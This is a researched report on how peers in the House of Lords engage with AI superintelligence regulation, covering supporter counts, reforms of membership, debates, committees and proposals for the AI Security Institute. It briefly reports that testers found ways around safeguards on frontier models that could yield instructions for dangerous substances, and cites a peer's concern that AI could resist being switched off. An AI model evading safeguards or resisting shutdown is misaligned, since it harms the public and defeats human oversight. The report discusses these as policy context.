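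Party discipline can also help a campaign. In the bus vote that the crossbenchers decided, Liberal Democrats voted 54 to 2, and in the other they voted 51 to 0, according to Parallel Parliament's *Earl Russell Alert Sample*. Persuading the party's spokesperson on a bill could therefore bring in 50 votes, more than the crossbench turnout in any of the six divisions above. From 1999 to 2005 the Liberal Democrats opposed the government in 264 of its defeats, and the government would have won 179 of those votes if they had abstained.

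The Liberal Democrats are pivotal again at present numbers. With the Conservatives they have 325 members against Labour's 232, and with Labour they have 311 against the Conservatives' 246. In December 2025 they sided with Labour in a vote on workers' rights, but the government still lost by 244 to 220. The minister Sir Chris Bryant complained that 25 Conservative hereditary peers had made the difference, Nation.Cymru reported. Without those 25 votes the government would have won by one. Some of the 25 will have since returned as life peers, but the Conservatives now find it harder to defeat the government alone, which makes Liberal Democrat support more valuable to anyone trying to pass an amendment.

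### Seats that outlast ministers

Peers have no election to lose, which affects how they spend their time as well as how they vote. Horne (2026), who worked as a lawyer for committees in both Houses, found in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that the Commons was weaker than the Lords at detailed scrutiny, partly because constituency problems take up so much of an MP's time.

A peer can also stay with a subject for decades. Ministers change jobs every year or two and MPs lose their seats, so campaigners have to keep explaining the issue to new people. A peer who takes up AI in 2026 may still be asking about it in 2046, and will remember what earlier ministers promised. On this argument, the benefits of a single briefing can last for decades.

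Lord Fairfax of Cameron is the most striking example. Opening a debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026, he told peers that he had first spoken on the subject as a hereditary peer in his twenties and had returned to it two years earlier (Parallel Parliament, 2026). No campaigner recruited him; he traced his interest to *The Silicon Idol*, a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. ControlAI helped him prepare the January speech, but his interest long predated the group. His career shows that a peer's interest can last, but it is weaker evidence that an interest that began with a 45-minute briefing would.

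Viscount Camrose's career supports a more modest version of the argument. He joined the Lords in 2022, became the minister for AI in 2023 and left office when the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. Many of his colleagues in the Commons lost their seats in that election, but he kept his and later signed ControlAI's statement. His former department no longer exists, but he can still question the ministers who took over its work.

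Fairfax thought there might be only five years in which to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there were fewer. If they are right, peers' long service is less valuable, because it hardly matters who will be in Parliament in 2046. The next general election is due by the summer of 2029, and until then most MPs are as secure in their seats as peers. The tenure argument is therefore least useful to the people most alarmed about superintelligence, although it would matter more to them if the danger took longer to arrive or if regulation needed decades of upkeep.

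### The hereditary peers leave, and some return

Less than four months after that debate, Fairfax lost his seat. A 1999 law had removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 remain, with by-elections to replace those who left. The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 abolished that exception. It received Royal Assent on 18 March and removed the remaining hereditary members when the session ended on 29 April.

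To get the bill through, ministers offered life peerages to a limited number of those leaving, after Conservatives and crossbenchers argued that they relied on hereditary members' experience. According to the House of Lords Library, 29 of the 85 hereditary members who held seats in March have stayed or returned, including three whose life peerages had already been announced in December 2025. The 29 include 15 of the 44 Conservatives and ten of the 31 crossbenchers. They keep using their old titles in the House, so Camrose is still called Viscount Camrose there, although his life peerage makes him Lord Berry.

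Half of the eight hereditary peers on ControlAI's list came back.

| Supporter | Group | Service as a hereditary member | Life peerage in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Bethell | Conservative | 7 years 9 months | No |
| Viscount Camrose | Conservative | 4 years 1 month | Yes |
| Viscount Colville | Crossbench | 14 years 9 months | Yes |
| Lord Fairfax | Conservative | 33 years 2 months | No |
| Earl Howe | Conservative | 41 years 6 months | Yes |
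| Lord Inglewood | Crossbench | 36 years 5 months | No |
| Lord Ravensdale | Crossbench | 7 years 1 month | Yes |
| Lord Strathcarron | Non-affiliated | 4 years 2 months | No |

That leaves the campaign with 40 of the 44 peers on its list, before allowing for other departures. Lord Colgrain, who spoke in Fairfax's debate and criticised the government for stalling on regulation, has also left the House.

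Fairfax is the best example of a peer with a seat for life, but his 33 years were not continuous, and Parliament has removed him twice. The 1999 reform excluded him, and he returned through a by-election before he was removed again. Returning in 2026 also depended on the party. The leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, said that the Conservatives would choose whom to nominate for their share of the new peerages, subject to vetting. A Conservative hereditary peer who hoped to return therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the leadership, however independent he had been before.

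### Retirement, attendance and abolition

Life peers also leave the House. Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former Labour defence secretary, used his retirement in 2026 to call for a ban on superintelligence. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, he compared the threat to nuclear war but said that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He wanted Britain to ban development at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere. He argued that the AI Security Institute could not do the job because its testing is voluntary.

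Browne had already said this while still a member, when he joined Hinton and more than 800 others in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public consents. Retirement may make him a more persuasive advocate, since nobody can suspect him of seeking a job. But he can no longer question ministers or vote, and the campaign is down to 39 supporters in the Lords.

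Departures like his are routine. According to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026), the Lords Library calculated in November 2024 that 301 life peers would be 80 or over by the 2029 dissolution if none left before then. By September 2026 the equivalent figure was 250, so roughly 50 or more of them had apparently died or retired in less than two years.

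A compulsory retirement age would speed this up. Labour's manifesto promised that peers would leave at the end of the Parliament in which they turned 80. In July 2026, a Lords committee proposed a retirement age of 85 from July 2029, falling a year at a time to 80. UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) gives the number of current members each approach would remove. The percentages below use the party totals for November 2026.

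| Group | Removed by a flat age of 80 in July 2029 | Removed by the phased scheme by July 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 63 (26%) | 87 (35%) |
| Crossbench | 68 (44%) | 93 (60%) |
| Labour | 72 (31%) | 109 (47%) |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (41%) | 42 (53%) |

The crossbenchers would lose the largest share of their members either way. A campaign that chose them because it expected them to stay would have to replace three in five of them within eight years, though not all at once.

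The committee also wanted members to attend at least 20% of sitting days, averaged over two sessions, according to the House of Lords Library. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill Debate* (2025) quoted an estimate that such a rule would have removed 154 peers between 2019 and 2024, compared with 70 for a 10% threshold. Some of those peers might have attended more often to keep their seats. Barber, in *Written Evidence RAP0006*, noted that of 966 members eligible during the last full Parliament, 28 never attended and another 127 attended fewer than a tenth of sitting days. The reform looks mostly helpful for campaigners, because it would remove members who were unlikely to vote on an AI amendment and might prompt some crossbenchers who now stay away to attend, though members who attend don't always vote.

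The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Retirement and Participation Committee's Report* (2026) appeared on 26 November. Neither rule was in force by early December.

Before he became prime minister, Andy Burnham promised more drastic early changes to the Lords, including a smaller chamber and its replacement by a senate of the regions and nations (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*). Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, who at 30 is the youngest peer, has her own bill to replace the House. In an interview about it for *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire* (Mortimer, 2026), she objected to membership being "a job for life". Even with a retirement age of 80, she could stay until about 2076. Governments have promised to replace the Lords for over a century without doing it, so campaigners needn't plan around its disappearance, but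 they would be unwise to count on any peer for 50 years.

### What a signature is worth

A Labour MP with a majority of 400 who signs ControlAI's statement could lose their seat over it. A crossbencher who signs risks nothing comparable, so the MP's signature naturally seems more impressive.

A signature is evidence of conviction only to the extent that people without the conviction would refuse to sign. In a hypothetical example, one parliamentarian in five believes superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. When asked, 60% of the peers who believe it sign, and so do 20% of the rest, out of politeness and because signing has no consequences for them. Out of 100 peers, 12 believers and 16 others sign, so a peer who signs has a 43% chance of being a believer. MPs in marginal seats are more cautious. If 30% of the believers and 5% of the rest sign, then out of 100 of these MPs, six believers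 and four others sign, and the chance is 60%.

The ranking reverses if signing is popular with voters. If 15% of the unconvinced MPs sign for that reason, they add 12 signatures to those of the six believers. The chance that an MP who signs is convinced then falls to 33%, below the chance for a peer. Peers don't face election, so they have one less reason to hold back when they are convinced or to sign when they aren't.

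The MP's signature is probably the stronger evidence of conviction, but by less than the size of the majority suggests. ControlAI's polling suggests that regulating AI is popular, so an MP might expect some credit for signing. But the MPs and staffers who expected the word "extinction" to put everyone off evidently saw a risk of looking foolish. Few voters are likely to choose an MP on this issue. The bigger risk for a Labour MP is annoying ministers, and that risk has grown as the government has backed away from the promise the statement asks it to keep.

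Crossbenchers may also have a reputation to lose. People listen to many of them because of their standing in medicine, science or the law, and an eminent scientist who warns of extinction risks that standing among colleagues who think the warning absurd. A peer with no relevant reputation risks much less, so their signature on such a warning is weaker evidence.

Neither signature is a reliable guide to votes. If ministers whip against an AI amendment, the MP will probably vote with them, as Labour MPs nearly always do. The statement doesn't commit signatories to a particular clause, so the MP can support binding regulation in principle and still accept the whips' assurance that this is the wrong bill. Only other engagements would stop the crossbencher from voting for the amendment, but they are a serious obstacle. At the upper end of Russell's range, two out of ten crossbench signatories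 would turn up to vote.

Signatories might well vote more often than that on a subject they care about. Crossbenchers vote in larger numbers on issues that engage them and stay away from those they don't follow, so a briefing could be more useful for getting a sympathetic peer to attend than for changing anyone's mind. Nobody has published figures comparing how ControlAI's supporters and similar peers vote, so the effect is a guess.

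Actions that take time or damage relations with a party are better evidence of a peer's commitment. Browne called for a ban on superintelligence that his own party's government has rejected, and Fairfax was still making speeches on the subject decades after his first. A campaign that wants to know how committed a crossbench signatory is could ask that peer to put down an amendment and stay for the vote.

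## Peers with technical, regulatory and security backgrounds

Very few members of the House of Lords are experts in AI, although the House's admirers call it a chamber of experts. There is no official count of peers who have worked in computing, but judging by public careers the number is probably between ten and 30 out of 796, or 1–4%. Most of them founded, ran or advised technology businesses. For example, Baroness Lane-Fox helped to start the travel website lastminute.com, and Lord Ranger co-founded an alliance of small British AI companies. Probably only a handful of peers have done research on AI.

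Other kinds of experience can still be useful. Even without knowing how a language model works, a former intelligence chief may have a good idea of whether the US government would sign a treaty.

### Four kinds of experience

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who joined the Lords in 2024, has the strongest technical credentials. He is an Oxford professor of electrical engineering who worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, decades before ChatGPT. He applied them to monitoring hospital patients and jet engines.

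Lord Rees is an astrophysicist, not an AI researcher. He is a former president of the Royal Society and has written about threats to civilisation for more than 20 years. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, one of ControlAI's backers. In June 2026 he told peers that talk of human extinction “may be an exaggeration”, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, although his background means he might be expected to be among the campaign's firmest allies. He worried more that the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet could cause a collapse that spread around the world.

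Several peers know about regulation or industry. Baroness Kidron directed films before she founded 5Rights, a charity that campaigns for children's safety online. Baroness Harding ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, and the regulator fined the company £400,000 over the breach. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat and a solicitor, advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy and declares this when he speaks. He still wants some of the strictest limits on AI of anyone in the House.

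Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former diplomat, chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and later served as security minister.

Others have medical or moral authority. Lord Patel, an obstetrician, led the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, led a review of the NHS's gender services for children. In January 2026, the Bishop of Hereford drew on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that good decisions depend on wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He found it hard to imagine anyone capturing these in an algorithm.

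Some of these peers may not be in the House for campaigners to work with much longer. Rees, Neville-Jones and Patel are in their eighties, and all three would have to leave in 2029 under the proposed retirement age, even at its initial level of 85.

### Does expertise lead peers to support a ban?

The table sets out what these nine members argued in debates in January and June 2026, as Hansard and Parallel Parliament record them.

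| Peer | View of a ban or moratorium | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Tarassenko | Unenforceable | Legal status for the AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| Lord Rees | Did not discuss it | Protection against cascading failures |
| Baroness Kidron | Did not discuss it | More autonomy and power for AISI |
| Baroness Harding | Against banning the technology | A commission on ethics |
| Lord Clement-Jones | In favour | Binding rules for developers |
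| Baroness Neville-Jones | Desirable, but impossible for now | Compulsory reporting by researchers and companies |
| Lord Patel | Would not work | Measured regulation alongside other countries |
| Baroness Cass | Broadly in favour | Legislation before it is too late |
| Bishop of Hereford | In favour | An international moratorium |

Only three of the nine supported a ban, and none of those three has a technical or security background. Most of the others wanted stronger regulation or a stronger regulator, which is much closer to the ControlAI statement than to the letter calling for a ban. A campaigner therefore cannot assume that an expert will end up asking for what the campaign wants. But nine people who chose to speak are not a fair sample of the House, so their views don't show that expertise makes peers more moderate.

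Tarassenko based his January speech on a five-level scale from researchers at Google DeepMind. A level 1 system is about as capable as an unskilled person, and a level 5 system outperforms every human being. The scale rates narrow AI, which does one kind of task, separately from general AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 as a narrow system, while Tarassenko put general AI at level 1 and expected the next generation of models to reach level 2. He concluded that the government should consult now on regulating general AI at level 2, because that level was much closer than superintelligence.

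He placed general AI cautiously even for the time. The DeepMind researchers had put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1, and models had improved a great deal since. But he changed his emphasis quickly as new evidence appeared. Five days later, according to Hansard, he cited an international scientific report which found that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated, and he asked for an expert group to investigate the consequences. By June he was telling ministers "We cannot wait", because Anthropic thought it more likely than not that AI would be improving itself by 2028.

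He did not explain in his four minutes why a moratorium would be unenforceable, but Lord Markham, a Conservative former health minister, gave a reason later in the debate. Lord Markham argued that North Korea had built a nuclear weapon even though doing so takes enrichment plants that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would help whoever ignored it.

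Neville-Jones objected on diplomatic grounds. She expected the United States to refuse to regulate AI while President Trump was in office, and to obstruct anyone else who tried. She thought Britain would have to act alone, and wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to have their use of AI audited.

Part of her forecast proved wrong within five months. In early June Trump set up a scheme for vetting powerful new models. Days later his administration gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to a peer in proceedings published by UK Parliament. The intervention was drastic, but the US acted alone and for its own security, so it gives little reason to think she was wrong about a joint moratorium.

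Patel also thought that stopping development would sacrifice too many benefits. He hoped AI would help scientists learn how proteins cause or prevent disease, and would lead to new sources of energy. Tarassenko's distinction between narrow and general AI weakens this argument, since a ban on superintelligence need not stop anyone from building narrow tools like AlphaFold. Patel's objection is stronger if the most useful scientific tools turn out to be general ones.

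### Replies from supporters of prohibition

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, responded to the practical objections by pointing to the size of the risk. He told peers that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey's median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation, so countries had to agree a moratorium however hard it was to negotiate and enforce. The size of the risk is a good reason to try, but it does not make a treaty easier to enforce.

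Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, cited the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements of the 1980s and 1990s as precedents, and Baroness Foster wanted verifiable commitments from every major country developing AI. Both noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if all the other companies and countries joined in, a condition that would be hard to meet.

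Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. He wrongly told peers that every country signed it within two years. Only 46 signed it, and ratification did not become universal until 2009. It is still an encouraging example, though governments had an easier task there because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes.

Lord Goldsmith, who told peers that he did not pretend to be an expert, had given the most practical answer three weeks earlier. The most advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which are made with scarce lithography machines and which AI companies install in enormous data centres. Governments could monitor and control AI at each of these points, and he asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Goldsmith's argument is stronger than Markham's as long as the leading models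 need data centres of that size, but that will reverse if developers learn to build such models with far less computing power.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would combine a ban with powers to monitor and control development in the UK. This partly meets Tarassenko's objection domestically, but the bill would have no power over a laboratory in California.

Neville-Jones already thinks AI could be catastrophic for humanity, so another briefing on extinction would probably achieve little. She and Tarassenko would need evidence that inspectors could find a secret AI project and that the US or Chinese government would let them look for it.

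### A Warnock commission for AI

Harding's proposal was the one other peers took up most readily. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee reported in 1984 and recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive for research beyond 14 days, a rule that has lasted for 40 years. In 1984 scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so the committee set the limit before anyone could reach it.

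Harding wants a similar commission for advanced AI, with philosophers, ethicists and social scientists among its members. She argued that AISI finds out what models can do, but nobody is responsible for deciding what they should do. Hunt added that Warnock had settled public concerns, which helped make Britain a leader in fertility research.

Tarassenko backed the idea and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, could facilitate the commission. In June he declared that he was a senior adviser to the institute when he asked ministers to fund a British AI model that the institute would lead. Expert peers often have links to the organisations they recommend, though Neville-Jones had also wanted the institute to play a leading role.

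The obvious problem with a commission is the time it would take. Parliament took until 1990 to turn Warnock's recommendations into law, eight years after she began. On the same timetable, a commission that started in January 2027 would report in 2029 and lead to a law in 2035, long after the dates that worry Cass and Tarassenko. Medical bodies filled part of the gap in the 1980s by setting up a voluntary licensing authority for embryo research, and AISI already does something comparable for AI models. But AI developers are competing to advance their technology, and embryologists were under no similar pressure to pass the 14-day limit.

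A clear limit would also be harder to find for AI. A 14-day limit is easy to measure, but governments, companies and researchers cannot agree on what artificial general intelligence means, as the former AI minister Viscount Camrose complained in January. A commission could perhaps set the limit at a particular ability, such as designing a successor system without human direction, but somebody would still have to devise a reliable test for it.

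Harding told peers in June that “Banning the technology is a really bad idea”, but her position may be closer to the prohibitionists' than that suggests. Warnock's committee supported embryo research within a limit, and Parliament made it a crime to exceed that limit. A commission on AI could likewise welcome most of the technology and recommend a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban would have to accept the risk that the commission recommended something else.

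Ministers have shown no interest. On 26 January, Harding argued that scientific work was not enough and asked for a commission. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AISI was already studying the science and working with other research institutes, according to Hansard. Clement-Jones complained that a Lords committee had recommended a Warnock approach eight years earlier and nobody had followed it.

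### Legal powers for the AI Security Institute

Tarassenko wants Parliament to make AISI an independent statutory body, meaning one whose existence and functions are set down in law.

Tarassenko's main worry in June was that AISI might not last. It was then a unit inside the technology department, and ministers could have closed it or changed its job at short notice. He pointed out that no other government organisation outside the United States had received access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. A future British government with Trump's view of AI governance could give up that advantage. He had proposed a private member's bill to protect the institute, but it was not drawn in the ballot.

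AISI survived when the new government closed the department that summer, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that by October AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models. Tarassenko was right that AISI's position depended on ministers, but the new ministers wanted to keep it. Even if a law protected AISI, a later Parliament could repeal it, though the government would have to win a vote.

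AISI now gets access to models only by agreement. In January Tarassenko asked the government to consult on compelling companies to provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and warn that its access to the most advanced models has been under threat.

Some peers would go further and let AISI stop a launch. On 16 June one of them told the House that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable, including some that might let users get instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released a model regardless. Lloyd did not dispute this, but replied that the government had advised companies on protecting themselves and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

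The case against compulsion is that cooperation has worked well. AISI has tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos for testing proved that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously, though his example shows this for only one company. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, had already said that a company more interested in profit might not be so careful.

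AISI has also gained influence without a statute. The letter that Burnham quoted to MPs in November, and asked the institute to publish, also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). A less sympathetic prime minister could have left it unpublished, which is an argument for giving AISI a legal right to advise Parliament directly, as Tarassenko's bill would have done.

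Ministers fear that Britain would lose access to foreign technology if testing were compulsory. That concern does not apply to a short law that only made AISI permanent and independent, and ministers have yet to give a good reason for refusing one. When Tarassenko raised the idea in June, Lloyd praised the institute and promised it funding.

### Select committees and all-party groups

Select committees make better use of peers' expertise than four-minute speeches do. On each committee, about a dozen peers from different parties choose a subject, collect written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations with the help of specialist staff. Ministers normally reply within two months, but they need not accept the recommendations. Some Lords committees are permanent, while others investigate a single subject for about a year and then disband.

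Peers may keep their seats for decades, but even permanent committees change their members often. The Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) lists Rees, Neville-Jones and Strasburger among 12 members who questioned the technology secretary in November 2024. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) shows that only three of those 12 were still members 16 months later, when Patel and others questioned the secretary's successor.

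Clement-Jones chaired the first Lords committee on AI, which published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in 2018. The committee opposed a general AI law and proposed a code of five principles, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It also asked the government to bring its unusually narrow definition of an autonomous weapon into line with other countries' definitions, but the Ministry of Defence declined.

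In 2021 a committee under Lord Arbuthnot published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which covered disasters of every kind. The committee called for an independent office for preparedness and resilience, led by a government chief risk officer. Ministers did not create the office, though they later appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which grew out of work by Cambridge students on existential risk, claimed some of the credit for that inquiry because it had pressed for a committee on the subject. The claim is plausible, but Rees and other peers had their own long-standing interest in extreme risks, so it is hard to tell how much difference the group made. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with no official powers, and outsiders often provide their secretariats. Clement-Jones has co-chaired the one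 on AI since about 2017.

*Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 report on AI in weapons, dealt with severe risk more directly. The committee asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command and control, and to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government restated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons but again refused to adopt a definition. Lords Browne, Fairfax and Clement-Jones all sat on this committee and later campaigned against superintelligence. A year of hearing evidence may be more likely than a 45-minute briefing to turn a peer into a committed advocate, although peers who already care about a subject are the most likely to volunteer for a committee on it.

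The Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models, published in February 2024, is less helpful to campaigners because the committee judged that an existential catastrophe was almost certain not to happen within three years and very unlikely within ten. It still called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. The Conservative government kept to its voluntary approach. In a letter complaining about the government's response, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, called the government's work on copyright “inadequate and deteriorating”, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

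The committee then moved on to other subjects. Stowell's final report as chair was about the growth of AI and creative technology companies, according to Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025). The first inquiry under her successor, Baroness Keeley, was about media literacy, according to Hansard's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026).

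In March 2026 the committee published a report on AI and copyright after hearing from 21 witnesses. It urged ministers to reject a broad exception that would let AI companies train on protected work, and to make developers disclose what they had used, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). Ministers confirmed in May that they no longer favoured a broad exception with an opt-out for copyright owners. Keeley welcomed this in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). This was a real change of position, but it followed a long campaign by Kidron and the creative industries and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

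The Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to the campaigners' subject in December 2025, when it took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. The crossbencher Lord Alton was then in the chair. By September 2026 the chair was Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence. Yet the summary of the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI has harmed. The committee's complaint that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems would still help campaigners.

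The committee report that best matched these peers' concerns in 2026 came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose 11 members are all MPs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's approach, including no legal right of access to models, weak controls on what companies do with AI internally, and no power to stop dangerous development. Twelve days later Burnham announced his four guardrails, and Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him that they echoed many of its principles.

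The Lords had no equivalent. When Lord Pitkeathley asked in January how well Britain was preparing for rapid advances in AI, the exchange included a complaint about “the absence of a specialist AI committee this year”, according to UK Parliament. Any peer may propose AI as a subject when the House chooses its next one-year inquiries.

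## Lords debates and questions on superintelligence

In the four weeks from 8 January 2026, peers raised superintelligence or very rapid progress in AI on five occasions, two of them debates. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that a Plaid Cymru MP was about to open that debate. Peers can evidently put the subject on the record, and they did so ten months before the Commons, but they had less success in getting ministers to say anything new.

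### How a peer gets an answer

The House starts its business with oral questions from Monday to Thursday, usually four a day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists four for 24 November, on VAT on second-hand goods sold online, young people's skills, autism, and, from Lord Clement-Jones, a tribunal ruling about Apple. Peers apply for slots in advance, and on some days a ballot fills the last slot with a topical subject.

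Each question gets about ten minutes. The minister reads out a prepared answer, the peer who asked the question follows up, and then other peers ask questions that the minister has not seen. Unlike the Speaker of the Commons, the Lord Speaker does not choose who goes next, so peers decide among themselves. When Lord Hunt asked about superintelligence on 26 January, someone had to decide that a Liberal Democrat would go first and a Conservative second, and later two Labour peers apparently stood up at once, according to Westminster Brief.

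Written questions are much easier to get because peers don't have to compete for slots. A peer can table several in a day, and departments have two weeks to reply. UK Parliament (2026) records a question about AI in NHS clinical decisions that a peer tabled on 10 June. The answer was due on 24 June, and the health department replied a week early. Lord Taylor's *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026* (2026) lists three questions on AI for 8 July alone, about tenants' disputes with landlords, hospital infections and the security of the financial sector.

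A question for short debate gives peers the most time. The sponsor either waits for the whips to find a slot or wins one in a ballot. The debate usually lasts an hour or a little more. The sponsor opens, other peers speak, and then a minister replies. Some debates are held in the main chamber and others in Grand Committee, which meets in a side room and is open to any peer.

Speakers share the available time, so debates with more speakers are shallower. Ten peers spoke before the minister on 29 January, and all but the sponsor were limited to four minutes. When Baroness Neville-Jones overran, a government whip interrupted to remind the House of the limit. In June there were 17 speakers, and Baroness Harding complained about "two-minute soundbites". A campaign that persuades more of its supporters to speak will make the speakers' list look more impressive, but each supporter will have less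 time to explain their points.

None of these procedures ends in a vote, so a minister can give an answer that satisfies nobody without risking a defeat.

### What peers asked for in 2026

| Date | Sponsor | Procedure | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | Short debate | Recognise the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence in the UK and seek an international ban |
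| 22 January | Lord Pitkeathley (Labour) | Oral question | Explain how the UK is preparing for rapid progress |
| 26 January | Lord Hunt (Labour) | Oral question | Regulate the development of superintelligence and discuss safety controls with other countries |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt (Labour) | Short debate | Propose an international moratorium |
| 3 February | Baroness Berger (Labour) | Oral question | Assess when superintelligence will arrive, and say when regulation will |
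| 4 June | Lord Holmes (Conservative) | Short debate | Introduce an AI bill covering every sector |
| 16 July | A peer from outside Labour | Oral question | Say when there will be AI regulation |
| 11 September | Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | Written question | Describe talks with other governments on regulating superintelligence |

Lord Leong, the government whip who replied, did not directly answer any of Fairfax's three specific requests. He accepted that advanced AI now mattered to national security and that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030, then listed the government's spending on research, computing and skills. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave its developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" According to Parallel Parliament,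 he said ministers were still working out what was best.

Pitkeathley's question cited *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Leong began his reply with AISI's work (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 22nd January 2026*, 2026). Four days later, Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the technology department, told Hunt that there was still debate about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it.

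On 3 February Berger asked when AI would surpass human capabilities. Leong replied that some experts believed it could happen by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", a much stronger claim than Leong had made. Lord Ranger then told the House that most experts expected superintelligence between 2040 and 2045, if it happened at all. Leong also misspoke, saying that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests in the last couple of months. In January he had told peers that it had tested more than 30 models in total. Campaigners quoting the official record may want to check both what the minister said and whether it was right.

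Viscount Colville asked that day whether Britain might copy a Californian law that requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong's whole reply was about investment, training 10 million people and support for small firms (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and did not get a date either.

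Holmes, who has his own AI bill, wanted the government to replace what he called its "wait and see" approach. In his debate on 4 June, Lloyd finished early, and a peer used the spare time to ask why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate. Lloyd answered that existing regulators understood their own sectors and the risks in them. That is a reason to prefer the current approach, but it was just as true in July 2024, when the King's Speech promised a different one. Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important aim and that regulators could best apply their own duties, according to Westminster Brief. She did not explain who would act where there was no regulator.

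On 16 July the minister opened by citing the regulation for growth bill, which would let companies test new products in controlled conditions. The peer who had tabled the question then asked when there would be AI regulation, and the minister replied that the government would legislate where it needed to. Another peer asked whether the new prime minister knew about and supported the policy of relying on existing regulators. The minister talked about funding and technical advice instead, according to UK Parliament.

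Goldsmith asked in writing about talks on regulation, and the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood replied 17 days later, on 28 September. Wood described AISI's cooperation with similar bodies abroad and Britain's role as chair of an international network on testing AI, which shares methods of measuring what models can do. He did not mention any talks on regulation.

### How many peers wanted a moratorium?

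In his debate on 29 January, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Five of the ten peers who spoke before Lloyd were supporters.

| Position | Speakers |
|---|---|
| In favour | Hunt, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Baroness Foster, Clement-Jones |
| Doubtful that it could work | Neville-Jones, Lord Tarassenko, Lord Patel |
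| Against | Lord Stevenson, Lord Markham |

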